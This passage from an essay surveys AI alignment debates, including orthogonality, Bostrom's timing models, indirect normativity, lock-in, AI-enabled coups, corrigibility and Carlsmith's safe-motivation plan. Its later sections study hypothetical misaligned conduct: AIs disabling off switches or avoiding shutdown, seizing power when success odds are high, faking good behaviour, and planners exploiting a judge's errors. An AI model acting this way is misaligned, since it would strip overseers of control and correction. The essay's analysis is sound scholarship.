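| Things matter, and any intelligent mind will act accordingly | 30% | 100 | 10 |
| Nothing matters | 30% | 0 | 0 |
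| Things matter, but an intelligent mind can be indifferent to them | 40% | −1,000 | 10 |
| Expected value | | −370 | 7 |

The possibility that nothing matters still cancels out, but the possibility of indifference does not. If the other two possibilities are equally likely, building quickly is the worse choice once the chance of indifference exceeds about 4%.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

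*That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of Yudkowsky's posts about his younger self, identifies the mistake as equating "right" with whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to do. If the word meant that, any sufficiently intelligent machine would do what is right more or less by definition. He had never argued for this meaning, or even noticed that he was assuming it. He had also excused himself from defining "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously, because he thought he had already proved that the meaningless case wasn't worth considering.

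*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how Yudkowsky saw the problem while trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thinking. He compared the effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and realized that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. A powerful optimizer could steer towards anything, given a suitable utility function, which ranks outcomes by how strongly the system favours them. He concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This is roughly what one might expect from a machine that gathers means while it waits to learn its goal.

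Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states the general point as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Even if there are moral facts, and everyone who fully understands them wants to act on them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought the man irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning, including at scheduling his pain for Tuesdays.

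The thesis is about what is possible, so it leaves open what is likely. A defender of the young Yudkowsky could argue that engineers cannot write a complex goal into a machine by hand, so the machine will have to learn its goals, and that learning what to value is not so different from reasoning about it. That is a fair reason for some hope, but Yudkowsky had been urging people to build at full speed without checking, which only a guarantee would have justified.

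In late 2002 he decided to stop. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he writes that his rule should have been not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that working out how to make AI friendly would probably take longer than building it, so a project that insisted on solving friendliness first would lose the race. Another reader replied that finishing sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Legg's objection is the determinists' argument about competition, and the reader's reply answers it only if rivals can also be persuaded or stopped.

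In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that the two still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So Yudkowsky no longer wants to hurry or treats a good result as guaranteed, but he may still hope that something more intelligent than present-day humans will one day do better.

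### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom argues for deferral without assuming that an intelligent machine will be good. His argument is in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage headed "Philosophy with a deadline". Haggstrom (2014) quotes most of the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*. Bostrom describes a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having the information sooner. A mathematician who solves a famous problem one year before somebody else would have gives the world one year's use of the solution, and often nobody needs it that year.

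Bostrom argues that superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, would outperform today's thinkers on the fundamental questions of philosophy. So he suggests postponing some of the eternal questions and working on "increasing the chance that we will actually have competent successors". He wants some of the best minds to move to problems where a slightly earlier solution matters, but he adds in a footnote that he doesn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics or metaphysics. *Superintelligence 29*, a summary for an online reading group, calls the more urgent problems time-sensitive and the others timeless.

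Bostrom's prediction has held up very well for mathematics. By his measure, anyone who started working on the Riemann hypothesis in 2016, hoping to prove it first, would have done better to work on something else.

Whether the argument also covers a given philosophical question depends on three dates. H is the year in which humans would reach a useful answer if they worked on the question now. A is the year in which people would have an answer they could rely on if they left the question to AI. D is the year in which somebody makes a decision that depends on the answer. Human work improves that decision only if it produces an answer in time (H ≤ D) and AI would not have done so (D < A). The dates below are invented.

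| Question | H | A | D | Does human work improve the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do numbers exist? | 2060 | 2036 | None | No, because no decision depends on it |
| Which AI systems should the law protect? | 2031 | 2036 | 2032 | Yes |
| Which military decisions may an AI make alone? | 2030 | 2036 | 2028 | No, because it finishes two years late |
| Who may settle other star systems? | 2040 | 2036 | 2050 | No, because AI answers in time |

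Now suppose that governments postpone the military decision. Human work becomes useful if they postpone it by two years, to 2030, but unnecessary if they postpone it by eight years, to 2036, because reliable AI advice has arrived by then. So delay can first raise and then lower the value of having humans do the philosophy.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose the decision is which AI systems the law should protect, and nobody knows how long humans or AI will need to find an answer.

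| Year of the decision | Chance that humans have an answer | Chance that AI has a reliable answer | Chance of an answer from AI alone | Chance of an answer from either | Gain from human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8% | 10% | 10% | 17% | 7 points |
| 2032 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 2036 | 40% | 85% | 85% | 91% | 6 points |

Human work adds the least if the decision is made in 2036, but that is also when the decision is most likely to be well informed. In this example, delaying the decision from 2029 to 2036 would do more good than doing the philosophy. The table also treats the two chances as independent, but a question that humans can't answer will probably be hard for AI too, so the gain from human work is somewhat smaller than the table shows.

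A is the year in which people have good reason to rely on an AI's answer to a philosophical question. Any chatbot will answer a question about moral status today, but that isn't enough. A might come late because no program can check the answer to a conceptual question. It might also come late if philosophy turns out to be harder to automate than engineering, as the computer scientist Wei Dai has long feared. Some human philosophy could bring A forward, for example by working out how to tell good philosophical reasoning from persuasive nonsense. That work has to be done before A to be useful, even if the question that people eventually hand over can wait.

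Haggstrom, a mathematician, mostly agrees with Bostrom but found an oddity in how he values discoveries. Two of Haggstrom's friends announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day as a separate group. Suppose that without either proof the world would have waited another ten years for the result. On Bostrom's measure, each proof has no value because the other would have arrived anyway, yet together they brought the result forward by ten years. This matters for philosophy because a society deciding whether to have any philosophers working on AI has to ask what would happen without all of them, although one philosopher deciding what to work on can reasonably ask what would happen without her.

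D is also hard to know in advance. A reader of Haggstrom's blog gave the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about a century old and which Google's early ranking of web pages relied on. The theorem could have waited another fifty years without harm, but not two hundred, and nobody could have said so when it was new. Haggstrom replied that people have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway. That seems right, though they can get the date badly wrong. *Superintelligence 29* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and thought the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. A member of the reading group answered that it may be hard to recognize when such work becomes possible, and that by then it may already be too late.

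### A procedure instead of an answer

Before people can safely leave ethics to a superintelligence, they must make it care about the result. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a proposal to do this by giving an AI human values before it improves itself beyond human control. But nobody can write down a complete and correct list of human values by then. Indirect normativity is meant to avoid this problem by giving the AI a procedure instead of a list.

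The best-known version of this view comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposes that the machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up together for longer. It should act where these idealized wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. For example, suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and understands Fred will hand him box B.

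Most moral disagreements are much harder than Fred's. If someone wants revenge, would knowing more make them lose the wish, or make them better at taking revenge? The answer may depend on which facts they learn first, and on whether losing the wish counts as correcting an error or as becoming someone else.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses alternatives, such as telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. But morality might be extremely demanding, and could require, for example, turning all available matter into blissful minds, with no room left for humans. So he considers another rule, under which the AI would choose the morally permissible action that humanity's idealized wishes favour. This rule leaves room for humans if morality permits it, but the AI would also need a theory of moral permissibility.

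All these procedures contain philosophical choices that somebody must make before the machine starts:

- Whose wishes count? They might be those of everyone now alive, or also those of the dead, future people, animals and AI systems.
- How does the machine combine wishes that conflict? If 60% of people would want one future and 40% another, majority rule gives everything to the 60%, proportional division splits the resources, and a demand for unanimity may leave the machine doing nothing.
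- What counts as an improvement in a person's thinking?
- How should the machine reason about evidence and uncertainty while it works all this out?
- Who, if anyone, may look at the answer and reject it?

The choice of whose wishes count can matter more than the other choices. If eight billion humans and eighty billion AI systems each get an equal say, humans make up 9% of the electorate. If the AI systems get no say but turn out to have moral status, the procedure will have ignored most of those it affects.

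Even if people ask the machine to settle these questions too, it has to start from somebody's wishes. Yudkowsky's proposal includes the idea that people's idealized wishes should govern how the idealizing is done, but different starting points could each lead to the conclusion that they were the right one. For example, a group made up only of humans might conclude, after long reflection, that only humans should have been in the group. Indirect normativity still greatly reduces the number of moral questions that people must get right in advance, though the few that remain are among the hardest.

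### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would give more of the work to people. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level. It should then spend a period, perhaps centuries, considering what kind of future would be best before it does anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection. People would get on with their lives in the meantime, and the discussion would include many people besides professional philosophers. AI could also help under this proposal. The long reflection is an attempt to move D for the largest decisions to some point after both H and A.

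The economist Robin Hanson called this a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 blog post. He argues, roughly, that large, irreversible changes usually grow out of many small choices that people make without asking permission. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something close to a world government to watch and restrain nearly everyone. That government might never agree that the reflection was over, and it could decay without competitors.

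A supporter can reply that the list of forbidden actions could be short. People could still found companies, change religions and argue about politics, as long as nobody launched a fleet to other stars or set up a government that no later generation could remove. Waiting would also sacrifice very little by some measures. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe makes about one five-billionth of the galaxies within humanity's reach unreachable each year, so a reflection of 10,000 years would lose about one part in 500,000.

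This reply answers part of the objection. A short list needs less enforcement than a freeze on all change, but somebody would still have to write it, and preventing a fleet launch by a single defector would call for close surveillance. The reply also doesn't address slow cultural change, which can leave a society unable to imagine the alternatives it was supposed to consider. But Hanson's preference for competition has a similar problem, because competitors can also make permanent choices, usually without reflection. MacAskill has since described a looser aim called viatopia, a state from which society could find its way to a very good future. Viatopia might include a long reflection but doesn't have to.

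### Decisions that may come first

Both proposals need time, and there may not be much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress within a few years. If the past hundred years had been squeezed into ten, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and governments would have had months instead of years to respond to each new weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some of the resulting problems to later AI systems, but argue that they cannot leave all of them, because some decisions will have to be made before good AI advice is available.

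The moral status of AI systems is probably a question that can't wait for a superintelligence, because people are already deciding by default how to treat these systems. Companies run enormous numbers of copies of their models, use training to shape what the models say about themselves, and withdraw old ones. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. If some future systems can suffer, wrongly denying them moral status could cause harm on a vast scale. A mistake in the other direction could also be serious. If legislators gave each AI system a vote, for example, anyone with enough computers could manufacture a majority.

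People can make some of these choices easier to correct without settling the philosophy. For instance, Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a model) of the models it has released for as long as the company exists. If Anthropic later turns out to have owed those models something, they will still be there. Keeping the weights costs little and in effect postpones D.

A society will probably give AI authority gradually rather than in a single decision. A ministry may let a system draft its rules, then approve routine ones, then handle appeals, and each step may be sensible given the one before. After some years, few officials would know how to do the work. The society would then have answered the philosophical question of which decisions humans should keep, even if machines make them better, without anyone having chosen the answer.

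The question of who holds power might arise earliest. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that seizing power has so far required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace them might not refuse, especially if somebody has secretly trained them to be loyal to one person. Preventing this depends mostly on law and security, but before the first coup attempt, the people who write the rules need some view about which uses of power are legitimate.

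Claims to resources in space are much less urgent for now. But Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so whoever first builds a large, self-expanding industry in space could end up with far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over celestial bodies but is much vaguer about who owns the resources extracted from them. Since 2015, the United States has recognized its citizens' rights to resources they obtain in space. Agreements to share these resources are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win, while each side can still fear losing, which is a reason to work on them earlier than the technology seems to require.

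### What people could and could not undo

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could make some decisions truly irreversible. Writers on this subject often use the word for decisions that are only hard to reverse, and slavery and the rule of particular dynasties once looked permanent to many people. Dictatorships change or end because dictators die, their successors want different things, their subjects rebel and their neighbours invade. A regime run by AI could store an exact description of its founders' values, with many copies to correct errors, and could consult a fresh copy of the original system whenever its administrators seemed to drift from those values. It could use loyal AI systems as police. If it also had no serious rivals, Finnveden and colleagues think, it could pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

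The claim is about what would be technically feasible, and it assumes that the founders can align AI reliably. This is uncomfortable for people who hope to solve alignment first and do the philosophy later, because the better the founders are at making AI pursue a fixed set of values, the longer a mistake in those values can last. Competition offers some protection, since a regime with equal rivals cannot lock in anything for the whole world. However, the rivals could agree to divide the world permanently.

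| Decision | What would keep it reversible | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Denying AI systems legal protection | Lawmakers can change the law, and companies keep old models | Past suffering is irreversible at once, and so is deletion without a copy |
| Giving AI systems votes or property | Strict limits on copying | When the new voters can block any change |
| Handing authority to AI | People can still do the work and switch the systems off | When the AI controls the means of taking authority back |
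| Letting one group take power | Rivals, free elections and soldiers who can refuse orders | When loyal AI has replaced all of these |
| Claiming resources in space | Claims exist only on paper | When self-copying probes leave at close to the speed of light and nobody can catch them |
| Launching a superintelligence that may kill everyone | Nobody has launched it | At launch, if it goes wrong |

By this measure, the clearest irreversible outcomes are human extinction and a worldwide regime that can enforce its own permanence. Sending out probes is nearly irreversible once they have departed. Later and wiser people could repeal most laws about AI welfare or asteroid mining, provided they still hold power. The question of who holds power is therefore more urgent than the others, because a bad answer to it can make every other mistake permanent.

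MacAskill and Moorhouse have since argued, in Forethought's *Better Futures* essays (2025), that a single moral mistake, for example about the value of digital minds, could make even a peaceful and prosperous world miss most of the value it might have achieved. How worrying this is depends on whether value keeps rising in proportion to the resources people devote to it. Someone who thinks a few billion happy lives already achieve nearly all the value possible has much less reason to worry about who controls the resources in other galaxies.

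### The cost of waiting

If delay improves so many decisions, it might also make sense to postpone superintelligence until philosophy has made more progress. But a superintelligence might cure most of what kills people, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. He notes that this risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies, so in the simplest model a launch certain to kill nine people in ten would count as an improvement. In his later models, the value of a life grows less than in proportion to its length, and he discusses giving extra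 weight to people who are badly off.

Launching later may be safer. Let p be the initial risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the share of people who die each year before superintelligence, and m₁ the much smaller share who die each year afterwards. The delay that gives people the longest lives on average is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. With an initial risk of 20%, and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. With an initial risk of 50% it is 9.4 years.

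These results depend heavily on m₀. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year, which is one divided by 40. But most people now alive will die decades from now, and only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. With that figure, the best delay at an initial risk of 20% is about eleven years instead of eight months. Allowing for the rising death rate of an ageing population reduces it to roughly ten. The comparison between launching at once and never launching stays the same, but a delay of a few years does considerably less harm than Bostrom's simple model suggests.

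The results also depend on moral assumptions. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give very different advice for the same risks:

| Moral assumption | 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 50% risk, no progress on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Wait 8 months | Launch at once |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Never launch |
| The same, and life afterwards is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once |
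| The same again, but extra years matter less to people who already have many | Wait 1.1 years | Launch at once |

Whether a year of life in 2080 matters less than one in 2030 is a moral question that people can't leave to a superintelligence when they are deciding whether to build one. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist, leaving out future generations and digital minds with moral status. His 2003 work, which he cites, showed that if future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. The choice between these two ways of counting may matter more than any number in his tables, and people have to make it before a superintelligence exists.

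Haggstrom called Bostrom's deadline argument "wise and balanced" in 2014, but he reads the new paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says that the models do not imply any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could drive development underground, become permanent or require a totalitarian system to enforce it. Hanson has similar fears about the long reflection.

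Bostrom seems to suggest moving quickly until the first system capable of superintelligence exists, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety work to go fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the real system and use its help. They could also ask it philosophical questions while it still had no power over anything, which would let several of the decisions above wait until after A. But before the pause began, they would have to work out how to tell whether its answers were good or merely convincing.

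## The view that safe AI is an engineering problem

Anyone who plans to ask a superintelligence about philosophy first needs one that answers honestly and stays under control. Many alignment researchers, including some who know a lot of philosophy, think engineers can build one without settling what is good. They think the job requires much less philosophy than Yudkowsky and Bostrom supposed.

### Muehlhauser's complaint and programme

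Luke Muehlhauser was a philosophy blogger who had spent thousands of hours reading the academic literature. In *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), he complained that philosophers rely on intuition without asking how brains produce it, and that they spend too much time reinterpreting dead philosophers. He also objected that philosophers could publish more easily on Gettier problems (puzzles about the definition of knowledge) than on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. He advised people with cutting-edge problems to study mathematics and science instead of philosophy, even if the problems looked philosophical. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy* (2013), he guessed that 99% of philosophy is "crap", compared with 88% of physics.

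But Muehlhauser also conceded in the 2011 post that "Philosophy itself is unavoidable", because many important problems are philosophical. He objected to how the profession works, not to its questions. A professional philosopher who commented on the post thought its readers could safely ignore most academic work, but working apart from the profession has a drawback. The philosopher reported in the comments having sent Yudkowsky's theory of decision-making to five leading decision theorists, and those who replied had not grasped the main idea.

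By 2013 Muehlhauser was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) he recommended that researchers make a vague idea precise enough for mathematics and then build something with it. His example was the study of causes. Philosophers had long disagreed about whether people can learn what causes what without experiments, and in the 1990s Judea Pearl and others proved that this is sometimes possible.

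For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, a sprinkler runs on half of all days regardless of the weather, and either one wets the grass. Over all days, the chance of rain is 50% whether or not the sprinkler ran. On days when the grass is wet, rain is certain if the sprinkler was off and still 50% likely if it was on. If wet grass caused the rain, the pattern would be different. So if no hidden factor affects two of the three, and no effects happen to cancel out, you can infer the direction of cause from the pattern alone. Software can now search for such patterns in seconds. Muehlhauser acknowledged in 2011 that Pearl built on philosophers' earlier work on counterfactuals, so his best example also counts in the profession's favour.

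MIRI had some success of its own. Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that two people who reason identically should cooperate even when each would gain by cheating, since each can expect the other to reach the same decision. Researchers at MIRI workshops turned this into a theorem about programs that read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Two such programs will cooperate, even though the rule looks circular, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Under this theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement itself. The statement that both programs cooperate meets this condition, because if it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate.

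Muehlhauser warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into machines, because they leave things out. For example, some very capable thinkers believed that Solomonoff induction had solved the problem of how to learn from experience. This method gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, and more weight to the shorter ones. But no computer can fully carry it out, so a reasoner that used it could not consider any world that contained the reasoner. Muehlhauser thought a mistake like that could be fatal in the first self-improving AI.

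### What deep learning did to the programme

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* listed value specification among its main problems. MIRI's researchers thought nobody could realistically write out everything an AI's operators want, so the AI would have to learn it, and they wanted a formal understanding of how to build such a system. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) suspected that the fastest route to human-level AI would be "some massive kluge of machine learning", unlike anything a safety-minded designer would build. That is roughly what happened. A language model has no separate part that states its goal, so theorems about how an agent should learn or keep such a goal mostly don't apply to it. MIRI reported in 2020 that its main new line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical work.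 Muehlhauser had left MIRI in 2015 to join what became Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and in 2017 he published a long report on consciousness and moral status.

MIRI's work on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, shows what it could and could not do. Nayebi (2026) calls corrigibility a promising alternative to encoding all of human morality, and restates five requirements for it that Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI set out in 2015, starting with shutdown on request. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that met them. If an AI gets 100 points for finishing its task and none if somebody shuts it down, it has a reason to disable the off switch. If it gets 120 points for being off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If it gets exactly 100 either way, it will leave the switch alone, but it has no reason to repair a broken switch or to put one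 in the next AI it builds. Soares and colleagues found no function that did everything they wanted.

### An AI that does as it is told

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thought developers could do without such a formula. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he uses the word broadly to describe an AI that keeps people informed, helps them correct their mistakes and leaves them in control. He proposes an AI that acts on its overseer's present preferences about what it should do. Nearly every overseer wants a machine that turns off on request and doesn't lie, and an AI can predict this without a very accurate model of human values. Such an AI would turn off because its overseer wants it to, so developers wouldn't have to balance any points.

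Christiano also argues that a corrigible AI tends to help correct its own errors. An AI with fixed goals will build successors with the same goals, including any errors. A corrigible AI that understands its overseer only roughly still knows that the overseer would like it to understand better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of AI adds two percentage points of error to its picture of what people want. With fixed goals, the error reaches 40 points after twenty generations. If people and their corrigible AI remove half of the existing error each generation, it never exceeds four points. So developers would not need an agent that "exactly shares humanity's values, philosophical views, or so on". The calculation fails if the error ever grows large enough for the AI to resist correction.

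Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave very differently once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. He would want a principle simple enough for people to formalize and check. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons instead of being a rule it stops to reconsider, but he grants that anything a system learns may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

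Obedience is also harder to define than it looks. Seth Herd argued in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) that obedience spares developers the hard problem of specifying human values precisely. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he was less sure that it would be easy. An AI that cares most about its latest instruction, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction, while one that cares most about its next instruction has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would then receive none. Herd suggests ranking shutdown first, openness to new instructions second and the current task third, though he admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack". Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that nothing competes with it. He said in an interview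 with Rob Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had tested this.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, expects these problems to have solutions. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he argues that intelligence and obedience are independent, so an AI of any intelligence could be fully obedient without loving humanity. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom used as a warning. Barak finds it reassuring because an AI that can have almost any goal can have the goal of following instructions.

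Barak himself raises the objection that obedience leaves the question of what is good to whoever gives the instructions. He points to Edward Snowden, who leaked details of secret American surveillance, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. Governments are unlikely to deploy AI that behaves like either man. Barak would keep people in charge of high-stakes decisions and have government AI put the constitution and other laws above the orders of any official, with records that the public can request.

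This is a sensible answer, but it requires somebody to rank the authorities an AI should obey. If a president tells an AI to ignore a court, the AI needs to know which to follow. An engineer can fairly say that lawyers and voters settle such questions all the time, and that nobody needs a theory of the good to know that a president should obey the courts. That works well in a country with decent laws and independent courts, but it doesn't help where the law itself orders persecution, and a government there could buy the same obedient machines. Herd makes the general point that this approach ties safety to "notoriously unreliable systems: humans".

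The alternative has a serious drawback too, because an AI that refuses bad orders on its own judgement may refuse good ones, including an order to let people correct that judgement. Scott Alexander (2024) discusses this problem in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a response to the complaint that researchers worry when an AI resists correction but would also worry if anyone could easily turn it evil. Training will probably leave an AI with a mixture of goals that nobody quite intended, and people can fix those goals only if the AI lets them.

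Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. One of Herd's readers argued that refusing by reflex won't work well, because the AI has to weigh a request's effects on other people, which requires understanding human values.

### Learning values from text

Matthew Barnett thinks models already understand human values well enough to undermine an old argument. In 2023, before he co-founded Mechanize, he wrote *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which distinguishes two tasks. The first is to find a function that gives the value of any outcome, in a form that people can inspect and use, and the second is to make an AI care about maximizing it. Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers used to consider both tasks hard, and that language models have made the first much easier.

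He takes an example from a 2017 talk by Soares, who used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom gets one point if the cauldron is full and none if it isn't. When the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.99% sure. The score doesn't penalize wet floors, so the broom keeps pouring. Mickey would have to add a term for the floor, another for the safety of anyone nearby, and more for everything else he cares about. Yudkowsky had made a similar point with a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building, which a genie could grant by hurling her out of it.

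GPT-4, which was new when Barnett wrote, could say that flooding the room was a bad result. It would also understand that it should stop at the brim if asked to fill a cauldron. Barnett claims that such a model can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could therefore use its answers as the function nobody had managed to write. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had endorsed the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

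Soares replies that he remembers people assuming an AI could work out what humans value and thinking the hard part was making it care. Barnett agrees that this part remains, but he wrote a year later that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, which is evidence about their behaviour as well as their knowledge. He seems right about ordinary requests. How models handle those is weaker evidence about unusual requests, and in some tests models have judged an act harmful and done it anyway.

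Even a good judge of outcomes can fail when a powerful system searches for its mistakes. Suppose one AI makes business plans and another AI, the judge, vetoes harmful ones but wrongly approves one in 10,000. The judge will almost certainly stop a single harmful plan. But if the planner generates a million harmful plans because they are the most profitable, about a hundred will pass, and the planner can choose the most profitable of those. An engineer would try adding a second judge with the same error rate, which would reduce the expected number from a hundred to 0.01 if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. But two models that learned from much the same text probably share many of their mistakes.

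Language models will also share mistakes with the people who wrote their training text. A model trained on European writing of 1700 would probably have defended slavery. In reply to a similar point, Barnett says that Yudkowsky's early essays asked for the judgements of an ordinary person, not an ideal one. Ordinary judgement is enough for avoiding floods and rescuing mothers, but it would be a poor basis for a decision that nobody could later reverse.

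### Motives that are good enough

If developers will never get an AI's values exactly right, they need a design that tolerates errors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks one is possible. He wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) shortly before joining Anthropic, partly as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence would take over the world to satisfy them and leave nothing that people value. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs would have such drives. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could create a nearly worthless future by pursuing even slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough.

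Carlsmith denies that developers have to build an AI that pursues such goals. Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI whose values are so good that people could let it run the whole future without being able to correct it. Carlsmith points out that even a perfect sovereign would take over the world. He would rather have AI that follows instructions and rejects any chance to seize power. Such an AI would have to care more about its actions than about their long-term results. Someone who is honest in this sense won't tell a lie today, even if telling the truth will lead to five lies next week. Similarly, an AI that cares only about whether its present action follows instructions will let people shut it down, even though it won't follow any instructions afterwards. In theory, this solves Herd's coffee problem.

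Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind can be somewhat wrong and still be safe. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout its training. The second AI may still be honest in every situation that matters, just as two honest people may disagree about odd cases. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, but can still recognize cats in photographs unlike those they learned from. Recognizing a cat takes a less exact concept than producing the most catlike image possible, and Carlsmith thinks that rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognizing cats. The planner with a million business plans is closer to producing the most catlike image, because it searches until it finds the errors in a concept.

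An AI's motives also don't have to keep it obedient on their own, because people can limit its chances of seizing power. Suppose an AI would gain 10 points by seizing power instead of obeying, would lose 5 if it tried and failed, and dislikes the act enough to subtract 3 points either way. With a 20% chance of success, trying is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 3 = −5, so it obeys. With a 99% chance, trying is worth almost 7, and its dislike of the act would have to be more than three times as strong to keep it obedient. This is why Carlsmith is much more hopeful about moderately capable AI, whose opportunities people can still restrict, than about full superintelligence.

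His plan has four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions where it has no real chance to do serious harm.
2. Make sure that it isn't pretending.
3. Learn to predict how its behaviour will carry over to situations where it could do serious harm.
4. Give it instructions that rule the harm out.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the last step, which looks most like moral philosophy. He argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that sabotage, escape and attempts to take over the world would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instructions. Nobody needs a moral theory to know that someone who asks an AI for a profitable company does not want it to seize power. Carlsmith worries more about whether AIs will fake good behaviour and how their behaviour will carry over to new situations. Researchers can study both with experiments, so the engineers' case is strong here.

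It is weaker where a task gives the AI a reason to look for loopholes. An AI that must earn as much as possible over ten years without lying may find a dishonourable method that isn't technically a lie. Making the rule absolute doesn't help much, since an AI that cared above all about never lying might say almost nothing to avoid the risk. Carlsmith concedes both problems. One of his readers objected that researchers wanted corrigibility in order to avoid this conflict between an AI's goals and its rules. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains that MIRI's confidence that such methods will fail comes partly from intuitions its researchers developed through technical work. Outsiders can't easily check those intuitions, though the failed search for a utility function is some evidence for them.

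### How safe is safe enough

A design that tolerates errors needs a limit on how many it allows. Barak wants obedience and honesty to "multiple 9's of reliability" before anyone uses AI where failure would be serious. If AI systems get ten million real chances a year to do something disastrous, a failure rate of one in a thousand means 10,000 disasters a year, while one in a billion means about one a century. Barak compares this to cryptography, where a slightly longer key makes a code enormously harder to break. Nobody knows yet whether adding computing power can make alignment more reliable anywhere near as quickly.

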